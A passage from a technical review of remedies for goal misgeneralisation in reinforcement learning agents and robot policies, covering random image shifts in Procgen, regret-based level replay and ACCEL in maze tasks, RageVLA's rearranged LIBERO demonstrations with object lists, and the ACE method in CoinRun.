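G_π = KL[π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s))],

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))².

Here s is the original image, f(s) is the altered copy, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Both penalties are zero if the actor's probabilities and the critic's estimate are the same for both images. When the alteration is a shift, the penalties train the network directly towards translation invariance.

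The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on new levels. Their shifts, which they call crops, used a border of 12 pixels on each side. The table gives scores as percentages of PPO's score without augmentation.

| | Mean over games | Median over games |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 112.8% | 97.4% |
| New levels | 132.7% | 114.0% |

The shifts helped mainly on new levels, and the lower medians indicate that a few games account for much of the gain. In about half of the games, shifting was the best of the eight augmentations tested. One of these was Maze, where the score on new levels rose from 5.7 to 6.6 while the score on training levels fell from 9.1 to 8.3. In CoinRun, randomly changing colours and textures worked better than shifting. The study gives no scores for random play, which Keshari recommends reporting for both training and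 new levels.

These results don't show what happens when the reward moves. The ordinary Maze game doesn't confine the cheese to a corner, so there is no corner shortcut to learn. In new CoinRun levels, the coin is still at the right end. No one appears to have published an experiment that used random shifts while training Procgen agents on a fixed reward location and then moved the reward.

Random shifts may improve performance for reasons other than translation invariance. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) examined a simulated running robot whose camera moves with it, so robustness to shifts has no obvious use. Without shifts, training made no consistent progress. But when the researchers switched the shifts off after the first 500,000 steps, performance rose slightly. They conclude that shifts mainly stabilise early learning. A higher score after training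 with shifts is therefore weak evidence that an agent relies less on position.

Shifts can also help robot policies. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) trained two VLAs further with PPO on LIBERO's Spatial suite, shifting only the critic's input images, by up to 10 pixels. Average success under changed conditions rose from 73.9% to 78.9% for π0.5 and from 66.0% to 76.0% for the other model. Each augmentation in the paper helped most with the changes it resembled. A shifted image resembles the view from a moved camera more than a scene with a moved object, so the average gain is weak evidence that shifts help policies reach for moved objects.

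### Choosing levels by regret

An agent can learn that the corner is the wrong goal only from levels where the cheese is somewhere else. If such levels are rare, ignoring them costs little on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents more often on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

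where θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In their corner task, cheese reached after d steps gives a return of 0.999^(d − 1). The table shows what this means for an agent that always goes to the corner first.

| Level | Best return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 10 steps away; the agent stays in the corner | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 |
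| Cheese elsewhere, 10 steps away; the agent gets there after 26 steps | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.016 |
| Cheese behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training averages over randomly drawn levels, whereas minimax regret training minimizes the policy's regret under the worst possible mix of levels. For this agent, the worst mix contains only exceptions like the one in the second row, which give a regret of 0.991. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on every mix of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level and that the search for the worst mix is perfect.

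The researchers didn't select levels by low return alone, because that also picks unsolvable mazes. When the cheese is behind walls, as in the last row of the table, every agent gets a return of 0 and there is nothing to learn. When they tried this method, unsolvable mazes usually made up around 80% of the selection, and the agents didn't even learn to reach cheese in the corner reliably.

In practice, a program has to search for levels with high regret during training. The researchers tested two such methods:

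- Prioritised level replay stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and alternates between trying new levels and training on stored ones.
- ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and stores the results if their regret is high.

If one level in 1,000 is an exception, about one in four batches of 256 random levels contains one. Ordinary training uses that level once, whereas replay keeps returning to it while the agent's regret there stays high. ACCEL can also turn one exception into many similar ones. Once the agent learns to fetch the cheese, its regret falls and other levels are replayed instead.

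Both methods require the best possible return, which is usually unknown. The researchers estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. For comparison, they also calculated it exactly, using a shortest-path algorithm in the maze tasks.

The experiments varied the share of exceptions from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on levels drawn from the same generator as the exceptions. In the corner task, ordinary training needed about 10%, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1% and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well at every share above zero in all three tasks. In the task with the cheese on a dish, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about 80 minutes per run, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because they also have to try out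 levels for the store.

The exceptions didn't always have to cover the whole maze. In another experiment, the cheese in the exceptions was always within a square region around the corner, but during testing it could be anywhere. Ordinary training did poorly for every region size, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

### Where regret-based training failed

The researchers tested one agent from each training setup with the cheese at 122 different locations in the same maze. Agents trained with better methods or more exceptions generally reached the cheese at more of these locations, but some still failed at particular ones.

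A poor estimate of regret can also make training worse. In the third task, the agent had to open chests with keys. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that had learned to collect every key would waste time in them. Suppose such an agent opens one of the three chests and has never opened more. Its estimated regret is zero because its current performance matches its best so far, but its true regret is large because it could open all three. In this task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

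Finally, neither method can repeat exceptions that never occur. When the training levels contained no exceptions, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The designer doesn't need to know in advance that the corner is a proxy, but the training system must be able to produce levels with the cheese elsewhere and reward the agent correctly in them.

### Rearranged scenes and explicit object positions

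Robot demonstrations can be rearranged in a similar way. *RageVLA* describes a policy trained on LIBERO demonstrations that a program altered by giving almost every object a new position and orientation. The program divides each demonstration into phases, such as grasping and placing, and keeps the gripper's path the same relative to the object involved. For example, if the gripper was at (12, 25) and the bowl at (10, 20), the offset is (2, 5). When the bowl moves to (40, 10), the gripper goes to (42, 15). The program then runs the new path in the simulator and discards it if the task fails.

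This produced 132,610 training demonstrations. The designers also moved tasks to other rooms and tables and rephrased the instructions. About 70% of attempted layouts placed objects anywhere within reach, and the rest used smaller changes. The changes had to be small for instructions such as "the bowl next to the plate", because larger ones would make the description false.

The policy also receives a list of detected objects, with a position and orientation for each. A separate network computes this list from DINOv3's features. It found over 99% of objects in new layouts, with a median error below 3 millimetres.

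The next table shows success rates on LIBERO-PRO's position test, in which two objects swap places. RageVLA's results are for the smaller of its two versions.

| Suite | π0.5 | *Video Prediction Policy 2* | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 17% | 58% | 94% |
| Spatial | 20% | 54% | 53% |
| Goal | 38% | 37% | 36% |
| Long | 8% | 20% | 51% |

RageVLA succeeded much more often than the other models on two suites, but no more often on Goal. It also did better than π0.5 when objects moved further. When only the target moved, by 28 cm along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of episodes and π0.5 in 10.5%. Along the other axis, the success rates were 49.5% and 7%. On ordinary LIBERO, RageVLA succeeded 96% of the time, slightly less often than the best models.

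This remedy gives the policy more information about position, because the list contains each object's coordinates in a fixed frame. But in the new layouts, an object's identity no longer predicts its location, so a policy that has memorised one place for the soup would fail in most of its training scenes.

The designers changed one input at a time in the Object suite to test whether the policy uses the list. The wrist code in the table is a compressed description of the image from the robot's wrist camera.

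| Change to the input | Original places | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Object list removed | 96.5% | 69% |
| Wrist code removed | 94% | 78% |
| Positions exchanged between listed objects | 21.5% | 3% |

In the last row, the camera images were still correct, so the drop from 96.5% to 21.5% is strong evidence that the arm's movements depend on the listed positions, even in familiar layouts.

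The designers did not measure how much the rearranged data and the object list each contribute. That would require training one policy on the new data without the list and another on the original data with it. The list alone would probably help little, because in the original demonstrations the instruction already predicts where the target is. When the list was removed at test time, the trained policy still succeeded in 69% of episodes after the swap, compared with 19.5% for π0.5 in the same test setup, which suggests that the new data matter a lot. But this policy had trained with the list and still had the wrist code, so the new data may not explain the whole difference.

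The approach may be harder to use outside a simulator. The network that finds objects was trained on exact positions from the simulator, recognises only LIBERO's objects, and requires the camera's position as input.

### Learning from new levels without new rewards

Sometimes the designer has only images from the new environment, with no rewards. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method for this case in *CoinRun*. They first trained an ordinary agent on levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin at a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of these levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The researchers think the agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come from avoiding monsters and lava, because it ran past coins and kept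 jumping against the right wall.

Their method, ACE, has four steps:

1. The agent explores 50 new levels, mostly by moving right, and saves images from the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no rewards.
2. ACE compares these images with training images that did or did not come with a reward, and produces two hypotheses about what earns it. In this case, they were reaching the right end and getting the coin.
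3. A person looks at an example image for each hypothesis and chooses the correct one.
4. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis to calculate its own rewards.

Both hypotheses fit the old images equally well. They make different predictions on the new levels, where a coin can appear far from the end wall and the wall can appear without a coin. According to the paper, ACE uses such unlabelled data to find diverse hypotheses, but the algorithm isn't explained in detail.

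| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without a human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with a human choice | 71.70% |

When no human chose between the two hypotheses, the agent pursued their average. When a human did choose, the agent turned back for coins that the ordinary agent left behind, so the improvement probably reflects a change of goal and not just better play. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

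The evidence for ACE comes from a single game, although Armstrong and colleagues call the problem solved. The comparison also favours ACE in one respect, since the ordinary agent had no extra training in the new levels. ACE is a proprietary algorithm developed by Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, so other researchers cannot check the method from the paper alone. Unlike regret-based training, ACE can use levels without rewards, but it still needs images in which the coin is away from the end of the level.
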